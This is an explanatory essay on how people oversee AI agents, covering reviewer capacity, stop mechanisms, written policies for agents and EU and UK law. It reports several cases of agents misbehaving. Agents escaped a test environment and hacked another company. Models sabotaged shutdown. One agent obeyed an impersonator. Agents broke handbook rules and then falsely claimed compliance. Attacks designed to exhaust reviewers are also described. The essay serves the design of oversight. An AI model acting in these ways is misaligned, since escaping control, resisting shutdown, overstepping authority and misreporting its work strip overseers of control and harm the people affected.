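A better log would help only with observing. The parts of the loop can also belong to different people. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment onto the open internet in July 2026, where 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. Hugging Face could only defend itself, because OpenAI was the company that could switch the agents off, and it didn't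 yet know they were responsible.

### Requisite variety

Even an unbroken loop can be too weak for its task. In 1956 the cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller needs as many different responses as there are disturbances to counter. If the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes, then

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

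Suppose twelve kinds of problem can arise in the leader's correspondence and she has three buttons: approve, reject and stop. At least four outcomes remain possible, although she wants only one, a properly handled message. For example, no button lets her say "tell him yes, but leave out the collaborator's name". Some products add such responses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service for building agents that can hand an action back to the operator, who can change its details or add context before it runs. The leader can also reduce the kinds of problem that arise by giving the agent fewer kinds of message to handle.

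Speed and volume also affect oversight. Chin and colleagues describe a security guard who passes a door every three minutes, which gives an intruder two and a half minutes to force it each time. Similarly, a leader who reads the log only in the evening leaves her agent unchecked all day. A company that can easily answer one freedom-of-information request may miss the legal deadline if a thousand arrive at once.

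They also separate what a controller can do from what it will do, and only the latter counts towards Ashby's law. A heating system that never runs at full power is no better in a blizzard than a smaller one. Participants in Verhagen's firefighting study were similarly limited because they could take over any decision but rarely did.

### Why people monitor badly

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation". Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which are often the hardest. As the automation improves, the operator also gets less of the everyday practice that would prepare her for those tasks, so she is less ready when it fails.

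Tsamados and colleagues describe how this gets worse over time. An operator who takes little part in the work loses situational awareness, her grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. Her skills fade and she becomes complacent and less sensitive to warning signs, so she loses awareness more often. Her organisation may then conclude that people are too slow to intervene and automate more of the work.

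The Patriot, an American air-defence system, detects and classifies incoming aircraft and missiles. Its crew can let it fire automatically or make that decision themselves. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

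The crew had the authority to hold fire but little information they could use to challenge the classification. Automation bias may have made them readier to accept it, but even a more sceptical crew would have had only a minute to decide and a poor picture of the airspace. Ten days later, another battery shot down an American jet and killed its pilot. Tsamados and colleagues cite the US Army's admission that Patriot operators "commonly lose situational awareness of air tracks", the aircraft and missiles on their screens. The Army also found that training standards were missing and procedures for autonomous operation were unclear.

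People who supervise coding agents worry about a slower version of this. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, in which 12 named gradually losing their understanding of the code as a leading concern and 13 named subtle bugs that pass review. The two are connected, because someone who no longer knows how a program works is less likely to notice that a change will break it. The survey measured users' fears and did not test whether they had lost skill. But the leader can expect a similar loss if her agent answers every journalist for a year, since she will no longer know which of them keep a confidence.

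### How much one person can review

An agent can act faster than a person can review its actions. If, for example, an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, reviewing an hour of actions would take five hours. One person could therefore review only a fifth of them.

Now suppose a filter escalates 10% of the actions, holding them until the person decides. Reviewing these 60 actions takes half an hour, which seems manageable. Suppose also that six actions an hour are harmful, that the filter escalates 80% of these, and that the reviewer stops 90% of the harmful actions she sees.

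- The filter escalates 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 harmful actions and misses 1.2.
- The reviewer stops 4.8 × 0.9 = 4.32 and approves 0.48.
- In total, 1.2 + 0.48 = 1.68 harmful actions an hour go ahead.

Even a perfect reviewer would let 1.2 an hour through, because she never sees them. Assuming that she stops 90% is also generous, because more than nine in ten of the actions she reviews are harmless and she gets used to saying yes. The table changes only how well she reviews. The last two rows use the rates at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, on average and after fifty or more requests.

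| Share of escalated harmful actions that the reviewer stops | Harmful actions that go ahead each hour |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 13.6% | 5.3 |
| 5% | 5.8 |

Escalating more actions can let more harmful ones through. If the filter escalated 20% of all actions and caught 95% of the harmful ones, the reviewer would see 5.7 harmful actions an hour instead of 4.8. But she would be reviewing for the whole hour without a break. If she caught fewer than about 76% of the harmful actions she saw, more would go ahead than before.

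*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget that each escalation draws on. Even a routine request that she is right to approve leaves her less attention for a dangerous one. An attacker could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down, or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

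Hourly averages also hide delays. If all 60 escalations arrived in the first ten minutes, the last would wait another twenty minutes for a decision. The agent would have to hold that action until then or go ahead without an answer.

### How people supervise current agents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, the February 2026 Anthropic study that Digital Watch summarised, has some of the best data on ordinary use. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's stretch of work after a message from the user.)

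This could mean that people learn to watch the whole run and step in when it matters. But someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so she has less need to interrupt. The rise in interruptions therefore doesn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also points out that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had.

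On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it. These questions are useful, but much of the supervision therefore depended on the agent recognising when it was uncertain.

Many people also turn the checks off. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

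*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an independent study, analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without an approval prompt, and in 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed. For example, someone who approves the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" is approving whatever that script contains. Because the study covers only reports of trouble, it can't show how often approval goes wrong overall.

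*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which went beyond what it should have done. When prompted about one of these overreaching actions, participants who had first written rules for the agent approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% and 46% in the other two conditions. Writing rules may not have made them more lenient, because they saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them. Participants in this experiment refused far more often than Anthropic's testers did, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

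An automated check can do much better on the actions it is built to recognise. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers had seen, and its performance didn't decline over a session. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The check is designed to detect actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, so it may miss subtler harm such as a broken promise to a collaborator.

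The most sensible division is probably to let software screen routine actions and save the person's attention for a few decisions she can understand. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 users preferred to check in at key milestones. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, recommends that an agent confirm the goal and scope before it starts and show which files or resources an action will change. Most of the developers found supervision demanding even when their overall workload fell, so the study also advises managers to count it as work and allow time for it.

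### Stopping work that is already under way

Even if the leader notices a problem and presses stop, the agent's actions may already be under way, as Mirsky and colleagues point out. An agent also depends on several pieces of equipment and software, often run by different companies. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent, but none of them stops everything. The table combines the last two.

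| Where the halt happens | What stops | What may continue or remain | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions it has already issued | The model's provider |
| Connections to tools and services | Use of that tool | Attempts to reach the same result another way | The organisation using the agent |
| The server running the agent's program | The program | A new copy, if someone starts it elsewhere | That organisation or a cloud company |
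| The servers running the model | Answers to the agent's requests | The program and the actions it has already requested | The model's provider |
| The processors or their power supply | Everything on that equipment | Earlier effects elsewhere, possibly without the logs that would explain them | A chip maker, regulator, data centre or electricity company |

None of these halts recalls an email or reverses a payment.

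An immediate stop can cause harm. Perez compares agents with chemical plants, where cutting the power may release heat and pressure that the running process was containing. Operators therefore shut a plant down in a fixed sequence of steps that brings it to a safe state. Safety standards for machinery similarly distinguish between cutting the power at once and cutting it after a controlled stop.

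The same choice arises in ordinary tasks such as moving a meeting. Suppose the leader stops the secretary agent after it has told six people that Tuesday's meeting is off but has invited only two of them to a new one on Thursday. Two people now expect to meet on Thursday, and the other four think there is no meeting.

*Pausing* prevents further messages but does not clear up this confusion. *Undoing* would restore the calendar entry, but the leader would also have to write to all six people. In a *safe state* here, everyone has the same correct information, and the quickest way to reach it may be to let the agent send the other four invitations. But if she stopped the agent because it was revealing a secret, she should cut off its email access at once and sort out the meeting herself.

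When there is no such emergency, an orderly stop could go like this:

1. The agent starts nothing new.
2. It cancels scheduled messages and other work in the queue.
3. It lists what is half finished, and the leader decides whether to complete or reverse each item.
4. She saves the log.
5. She withdraws the agent's access to her accounts and checks that nothing is still running.

If she withdrew the agent's access first, it couldn't cancel its scheduled messages or send corrections, and she would have to do both herself.

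How much the operator can undo depends on the action. She can restore a deleted calendar entry or correct a mistaken email, but she can't take back a name that a journalist has already seen. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends checkpoints, saved states that a developer can return to, both for code and for an agent's other actions. They work best for things the operator controls, such as her own files. For email, a delay may help more. If the agent's messages waited ten minutes in the outbox, she could stop one after noticing a mistake.

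### Who can stop an agent, and whether it obeys

The first three steps of the orderly stop rely on the agent's cooperation. That is reasonable when the agent is working properly, but she also needs a stop that works when it isn't. In tests of thirteen models that Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish a task. Telling them to allow the shutdown didn't reliably prevent this, and most resisted more when that instruction was in the developer's standing instructions instead of the user's message. These were artificial tests of models from 2025. In a benchmark with more realistic scenarios, resistance to shutdown appeared in about 16% of cases and was among the least common kinds of misbehaviour.

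Agents can also obey too readily. In another case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. It did so, deleted its files and gave him its administrator rights.

Putting the stop outside the agent can remedy both problems. A language model can't send an email by itself. It produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account carries it out. If the leader withdraws that program's access, the email isn't sent, whatever the model produces. The email service, not the agent, should check that the person withdrawing access is entitled to do so.

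Even when an agent can be stopped, someone still has to stop it. Perez had two language models classify incidents from a public database of harm involving AI, and they found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Many of these involved deepfakes or fraud, so the figure is weak evidence about agents in particular. In cases involving agents where a stop was possible in principle but didn't happen, the usual obstacle was a lack of technical means.

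But giving people a way to stop an agent may not be enough. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When another rider became trapped on the same escalator in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. We can't tell from one rescue whether the campaign worked, but reminding people takes little effort.

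The leader's colleagues may need a way to pause her agent themselves. If it starts writing to journalists while she is on a flight, the first person to notice will probably be a collaborator or an assistant, who has no access to her account. She could let one of them pause the agent without letting them read her mail, and tell them she would rather they paused it needlessly than waited for her to land.

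## Setting an agent's purposes and limits in advance

A colleague can pause the leader's agent during her flight only after something has started to go wrong. Before she boards, the leader can decide what the agent should aim for, what it may not do and when it must ask her. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight, in which the operator shapes the conditions under which the agent acts instead of reviewing each act. It adds to live monitoring without replacing it, since the agent must still bring her back in at the points she has chosen.

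### From "over the loop" to anticipatory oversight

In *Preposition Salad*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) tried to sort out the competing terms for a person's place in, on, over, along or under "the loop". According to *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review that describes their scheme, a person *over* the loop has power over the system's goals and constraints.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) asks instead whether the system would produce its output without the person. She is in the loop, as a gate, if the system wouldn't produce the output without her. If it would, but she can prevent or change the output, she is on the loop, as a switch. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the shift from gate to switch comes between level 5, where the computer needs approval, and level 6, where the person has time to veto.

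A person can intervene in a system while it runs, afterwards (to change what it does next) or beforehand. For example, a car's emergency braking acts too fast for anyone to correct, but a person can influence it in advance by adjusting its sensitivity. Baum and Laux distinguish this anticipatory oversight from ordinary design, which also limits what a product will do later. They argue that anticipatory oversight concerns a system already in service, fits it to a particular setting and, most importantly, lets the person revise the limits after seeing how the system behaves.

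*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a consensus paper from a research seminar, also discusses guardrails that people set before deployment. These proposals give the operator a role but contain little about what she has to write down, whose reasons it should express, or who is accountable for a failure. Baum, Kiener, Langer and Laux try to answer these questions.

### The normative agenda

They call what the operator writes a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content:

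- *Purposes* are what the agent should pursue, and which purpose comes first in a conflict.
- *Bounds of authorisation* are the actions, tools, data and people that are within or beyond its remit.
- *Considerations* are the values, duties and norms it should weigh when no rule settles a case. These are the operator's distal reasons, as far as she can state them.
- *Triggers for escalation* are the conditions under which it must hand a decision back, such as high stakes, an unfamiliar situation or a worrying pattern across many actions.

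The leader, who has ten half-hour slots a week, might write this:

| Part | Sample agenda |
|---|---|
| Purposes | First, see that my students can meet me in the week they ask. Second, keep my commitments to collaborators and funders. Third, help journalists. If these conflict, normally follow this order. |
| Bounds | Keep four of the ten slots for my students until Thursday noon. You may offer anyone else a slot next week. Send unpublished manuscripts only to their co-authors. |
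| Considerations | Students tend to ask late, and a hesitant message may be urgent. Supervision is one of my main duties, so judge the diary by the whole week. |
| Triggers | Ask me before you turn a student away. Tell me the same day if fewer than three quarters of the students who asked this week have a meeting. I haven't decided whether other groups' students count as mine, so ask me about them. |

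In the week when she lost her student meetings, journalists and collaborators took all ten slots on Monday. Under this agenda, the agent would give them six slots, keep four for students, and offer the other four people a slot the following week. When six students asked on Wednesday, four would get the reserved slots, and the agent would ask her about the other two before replying. She could then move a journalist or stay late.

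With only the triggers, she would have been alerted on Wednesday, but every slot would have been taken and she would have had to cancel on somebody. If she had only reserved slots, two students would have been refused without her knowing.

The second trigger works better if it is based on the share of students who got a meeting than on the share of refusals that went to students. Suppose it applied when students received more than half of all refusals. In a week when the agent turned away twenty journalists and six students, students would account for only 23% of refusals, so the trigger would not apply even if no student got a meeting. Counting the share of students who got a meeting also includes students whose messages the agent left unanswered.

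The agenda doesn't have to be complete. Her roles supply many defaults, and Baum and colleagues ask only that she state what she can and mark what she hasn't decided. They want it to include reasons as well as rules, because a good rule can stop applying when new facts emerge. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited press requests, but not if one turns out to be from a long-standing collaborator writing a newspaper article.

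The leader should still use precise rules where she can, as with the four slots. Giving the reason for each rule helps the agent recognise when the rule no longer serves its purpose and ask her about it.

### Making the agenda bind

An agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent respond to it. Baum and colleagues distinguish three families of mechanism.

*Alignment* shapes the agent's own dispositions so that it gives students priority in response to the leader's reasons for doing so. *Internal containment* builds limits into the agent's decision process, and these hold whatever its dispositions are. In one design they cite, one component works out which kinds of action are permissible, a second chooses the most effective of these, and a third blocks anything else. *External containment* puts the limits outside the agent, for example through restricted network access or a monitor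 that hands a decision to a person.

The secretary agent needs all three. The calendar software can block anyone who isn't on a list of students from booking a reserved slot, however persuasive the request. But no simple check can detect that a hesitant message is urgent, so that line of the agenda depends mostly on alignment. Alignment is the hardest part of the system for the leader to verify, and a student in trouble has to rely on it.

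### Running, inspecting and revising

Baum and colleagues expect the first agenda to be wrong in places, so they describe a repeating cycle. The operator specifies the agenda, perhaps after trying a draft on a simulated inbox, and the agent follows it. The operator then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

Inspecting the log can reveal commitments she held but had never written down. If she sees that an unpublished manuscript went to six people, she may realise she wants a stricter standard of confidentiality than her institution requires. Inspection can also reveal cases where the agenda had no rule for which consideration takes priority. It also gives other people a chance to object. A student may reasonably think a meeting next week is no use to him, even if the leader was satisfied with it.

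Some inspections happen daily and others over months. A change of role, such as becoming head of department, calls for a broader rewrite of the agent's rules. She can't read every message, and a million machine-readable justifications would be useless to her, so she needs a log that groups messages by sender and by what the agent did. Revisions also have to take effect quickly. If she changes a rule on Friday and the agent follows the old one for another fortnight, she won't learn anything about the new rule from her next inspection.

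In this cycle, the leader's omissions affect other people. She discovers what she forgot to write only after some students have gone without a meeting. That may be tolerable when the agent manages her diary, since she can apologise and see them the next week, but it is a poor way to learn which secrets the agent must keep. For irreversible actions, she would do better to start with narrow limits and widen them as she learns.

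### How well agents follow written policies

Using an agenda also assumes that agents will follow a standing document. Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HANDBOOK.md* with 65 office tasks at ten fictional companies. Each task came with a handbook of 20 to 124 pages and an ordinary request, such as dealing with the day's unread email. Software checked the results against 824 criteria, 28% of which concerned things the agent should not have done. An agent passed a task only if it met every criterion.

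In July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of trials. Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 have since each reached 52.3%, according to the newer HANDBOOK.md results on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page.

An agent can get such a score while doing most of the work correctly. A task has about 13 criteria, and an agent that met each one independently 95% of the time would pass about 51% of tasks. But Panavas and colleagues found that agents often missed an important criterion, such as an approval or a hold.

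In one task, a vice-president ordered a dismissal by email, although only two other named people could authorise one. GPT-5.5 carried it out in every trial the researchers examined. In one trial, it searched for the required authorisation, found none and went ahead. In another task, an analyst had approved his own $7,500 expense. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had posted the approval, then reasoned its way to the false conclusion that the analyst was the finance controller.

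In nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook. This is a serious problem for the cycle of revision, so the leader should inspect the calendar and the sent messages rather than rely on the agent's account.

The leader's half-page agenda should be easier to follow than a long handbook, and it includes an instruction to ask for clarification, whereas the agents in this test were instructed not to ask. Still, the agent in the dismissal case had found the rule and failed because it faced an insistent request, and the leader's inbox is full of such requests.

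Other tests had similar results, though some used older models. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), GPT-5 succeeded at 98.2% of tasks but scored only 35.2% on rule compliance, so an operator who checked only task success would have missed most of the violations. *MANTRA* (2026) tested six models on 285 tasks, and none reached very high compliance with the written procedures.

A separate check can help. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) added a second agent that reads the conversation and the policy and tells the first how to correct itself. On airline customer-service tasks, the share of tasks that an agent got right in all four attempts rose by 6 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model. Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing hard rules with software outside the model, as the calendar would with the reserved slots.

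### Four failures and who answers for them

When an agenda doesn't work, Baum and colleagues ask where in the cycle it failed. In this table, the provider is the company that supplies the agent.

| Failure | Example | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | The leader writes nothing about students, and journalists fill her week | The leader |
| Translation: the system doesn't give the agent the agenda in a usable form | She writes "keep four slots for students, unless a grant is due", and the settings page saves only the first half | The provider |
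| Compliance: the agent acts against the agenda | A journalist says he is in a hurry, and the agent gives him a reserved slot | The provider |
| Inspection: nobody compares what the agent did with the agenda | The log lists three weeks of refused students, and she never opens it | The leader, or the provider if the log is unreadable |

These categories are useful because each kind of failure needs a different fix. Rewriting the agenda won't help if the settings page keeps cutting it short. But telling the failures apart requires a record of what the leader wrote, what the agent received and what it did.

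Even then, it can be unclear who is at fault. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that ambiguity in a policy can look like an agent's error. If the agent gives a reserved slot to a former student, the leader may call it disobedience, while the provider may say that the leader never defined "my students". An operator who knows that agents often break written rules shares responsibility for a leak if she relies on a written rule alone to protect a secret.

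Baum and colleagues can accept that last point, because in their view one person's greater responsibility doesn't reduce anyone else's. The leader and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm. Deciding whom the injured person should ask first may be harder than they suggest, since the leader and the provider each have an incentive to send him to the other.

### Answerable without being at fault

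A leak can happen even when nothing in the table has gone wrong. Suppose the agent sends a confidential draft to a co-author, as the agenda allows, and the co-author's email account automatically forwards it to an inbox that his whole laboratory can read. The leader had no reason to expect this. Under many theories of responsibility, nobody would be responsible for the leak, because nobody foresaw or controlled it.

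Baum and colleagues hold that she is still answerable. They model her case on one from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener, in *Internal Research WiP*, argues that the driver is responsible in one sense, which he calls *strict moral answerability*. A person is answerable if others may demand an explanation from them. This answerability is strict because it doesn't depend on fault, and it is weaker than blame.

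The leader could justify what happened by arguing that the agenda was sound, or admit a flaw and explain why it would be unfair to blame her for it. She could also show that the harm lay outside her role or that the agent didn't cause it. If she has none of these defences, she can apologise. The collaborator may demand a response even if she can't reconstruct why the agent acted as it did.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can answer for a harm only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and she has no such opportunity if the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against harms of that type. The leader had that opportunity when writing and revising the agenda.

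The reply is persuasive for someone in her position, because she chose to delegate, has a duty to protect the draft, and can change the agenda so that it doesn't happen again. But strict answerability gives the collaborator only an explanation. Baum and colleagues leave open the separate question of whether anyone owes him compensation.

### Unforeseen cases, false reassurance and luck

No operator can foresee every case, but Baum and colleagues argue that she doesn't have to, because the agenda can require the agent to escalate unfamiliar situations and she can revise it afterwards. That helps only if the agent recognises that a situation is unfamiliar. They cite a 2025 study in which language models handled tidy ethical examples well but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details from many irrelevant ones. An inbox also contains mostly irrelevant detail, though newer models may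 be better at finding what is relevant.

An agenda, a log and a schedule of reviews could also look like control without providing any. Baum and colleagues accept this risk but argue that their proposal makes empty oversight easier to spot, because an agenda that gives reasons is visibly different from a checklist, and reading records for patterns is different from filing them. They also point out that the leader remains answerable whether or not her oversight was a formality.

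That last reply could backfire. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that organisations sometimes shift responsibility for failures onto individual overseers, who become scapegoats. A university could give the leader no time to read her logs and still send her every complaint, and making her answerable could easily come to mean blaming her. Baum and colleagues therefore insist that organisations treat time for inspection as a requirement.

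The tracking test checks for the illusion more directly. The leader could move students from first to third place in a simulated week and see whether the agent's bookings change.

Luck is harder to deal with, because two leaders could write the same agenda with the same gap, and only one might receive the message that exposes it. Baum and colleagues say that both are answerable for how their agents behave, and that luck affects only whether an answer ends in a justification, an excuse or blame. In practice, though, only the unlucky leader will have to answer to an injured collaborator. It would be fairer to judge both by what they could have known when they wrote the agenda and by whether they kept reading the log.

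Baum and colleagues think present systems probably don't fully meet their requirements. They conclude that people should postpone deployment for high-risk uses that need this kind of oversight until systems meet them. That would be excessive for an agent that manages a diary, but it is sensible for one whose mistakes could seriously injure someone.

They also list open questions, including how operators write agendas in practice, which tools help them express reasons instead of flat rules, and how many actions a person can inspect before losing concentration. The policy benchmarks don't answer these questions, because experts wrote the handbooks and software inspected the actions. They also don't test whether an agent keeps to a ranking of purposes while its operator revises that ranking over several weeks. A trial could give some research-group leaders an agenda and a weekly review, and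 others only a log and a stop button. After three months, the researchers could compare the people each agent had turned away with the people its operator had most wanted to see.

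## What law and public policy require

The research-group leader can decide whether to write an agenda for an agent that answers her email, but she would have less choice if the agent sorted applications for a research post. The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk, along with software for some decisions in education, credit and policing. Article 14 requires that people can oversee such systems.

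### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of that article of the EU AI Act as of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amendment. The opening paragraph, which INNOQ's *Article 14* reproduces, requires AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which the AI system is in use". According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), oversight particularly concerns risks that remain after a system meets the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity.

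The article then lists five things that the person overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table shortens the wording and applies it to the research post. Most of the original wording is on the activeMind.legal website.

| The overseer must be able to | With an agent that handles job applications |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | The leader knows that it misjudges foreign degrees, and notices when rejections rise |
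| Stay aware of automation bias | She remembers that she may favour a candidate because the agent ranked him first |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 7 means "suitable" or only "better than the others" |
| Decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it | She interviews someone the agent ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She halts it without leaving candidates with contradictory messages |

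None of this requires her to be what Baum and Laux call a gate, approving every step; she has to be a switch. Article 14 requires a gate only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The provider must build in the means of oversight or identify what the deployer should set up. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). The leader's university would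 probably be the deployer. If it made her responsible for overseeing 200 applications but gave her no time to read them, it would struggle to show that she had the necessary support.

A deployer can also take on a provider's duties without meaning to. Article 25 transfers them to anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Using a general-purpose secretary agent to rank job applications may count as such a change.

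The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* concludes that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can display a warning about over-reliance, but it can't control whether the university gives the leader an afternoon or ten minutes for the task.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The December 2027 date applies to recruitment software. Since August 2026, though, the Act has required chatbots and other interactive systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI, a rule that probably covers an agent that corresponds with applicants. The Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to address several risks,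 including loss of human control.

### How the wording fits an agent

Article 14 suits a system whose output a person can accept or reject. The leader can ignore a ranking of candidates, for example. But if the agent also emails the candidates, its output takes effect at once. She can't undo a rejection email. She can write again to offer an interview, but by then the candidate may have taken another job.

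The overseer must also be able to decide not to use the output "in any particular situation". While handling 200 applications, the agent might send reminders, check references and answer questions about the salary. Few of those actions would look like situations that call for a decision by the leader.

Baum and colleagues argue that Article 14 still requires effective oversight of high-risk agents, and that limits set beforehand can help to provide it. They match features of their proposal to the items on the list:

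- If the leader can compare a record of the agent's actions with her agenda, she can monitor it and detect anomalies.
- If the agenda expresses her reasons, and the agent works from those reasons, she can interpret what it does.
- If she can revise the agenda, and the agent hands decisions back when a trigger applies, she can override or stop it.

The last match is the weakest, because revising the agenda on Friday doesn't help a candidate the agent rejected on Thursday. Baum and Laux accept that limits set beforehand shape a whole process but can't change a particular decision. The agenda therefore meets this part of Article 14 only if its triggers involve the leader before the agent acts.

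The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) accepts that oversight can take place before deployment but considers real-time oversight the most consequential, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. The phrase "in use" also seems to support this view. Baum and Laux answer that a product can be in service from its provider's point of view even while its deployer is between runs. On their reading, if the leader edits her agenda on Sunday with the agent switched off, she is still adjusting a system in service. A court could read "in use" more narrowly.

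A designer can satisfy both views by controlling some actions more tightly than others. For example, the agent could follow up on references under written rules but hold every rejection until the leader has looked at it.

It is less clear who has to write the agenda. Baum and colleagues think the task could fall to the deployer under Article 26, while the provider would have to design an agent that can follow an agenda. They leave open whether writing one could count as a "substantial modification" of the system, which would make the deployer a provider. That result would be unfortunate because it would discourage deployers from setting their own limits.

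### Oversight and automated decisions

Even if an agenda counts as oversight, the agent's decisions may still not count as human ones. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Unlike Article 14, it already applies. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person in the loop.

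European regulators have warned that an organisation cannot escape the rule on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement", in guidance quoted by *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The EU's Court of Justice has also held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so adding a person at the end of the process may not be enough to avoid the rule.

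Managers and psychologists often help to design and configure the models that score job candidates. According to *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), that alone does not count as meaningful involvement. Employers also have to ensure meaningful human involvement in the decision on every candidate, including those with low scores. If a manager read only the ten highest-scoring of 200 applications, the agent would have decided the other 190.

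The ICO and Baum and colleagues address different legal questions, so the ICO's view is not a direct objection to theirs. Article 14 concerns whether someone can control the system, while data protection law concerns whether someone considered this applicant. A careful agenda could help someone control the system and still leave 190 people with an automated rejection.

### The UK committee and three tests

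In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful involvement in automated decisions (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The committee wants Parliament to strengthen the UK's data protection rules to reflect this.

Some American laws require less human control. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes a 2025 Virginia law under which AI may not make critical criminal-justice decisions without some "human involvement". A Kentucky law from the same year makes human review depend on the risk or how the AI is used. A judge who signs whatever the software recommends might satisfy the wording of the Virginia law but would not meet the committee's standard.

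The committee's full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee would also prohibit very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able to evade effective human control. These recommendations to the government have no legal force.

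The proposed law would place lighter duties on low-risk uses, and the committee's examples include shopping and simple administrative tasks. The secretary agent would probably be in this category, although even a routine note can reveal a secret.

The committee wants a reviewer to be informed and independent enough to form a view that the system has not simply shaped. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that she also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government who was writing in a personal capacity, proposes three tests for human involvement:

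- *Controllability* depends on whether the person has the information, time and technical means to intervene.
- *Authority* depends on whether her organisation really allows her to disagree with the system.
- *Contestability* depends on whether the person affected knows that AI played a part, and can get reasons, challenge the decision and obtain a remedy.

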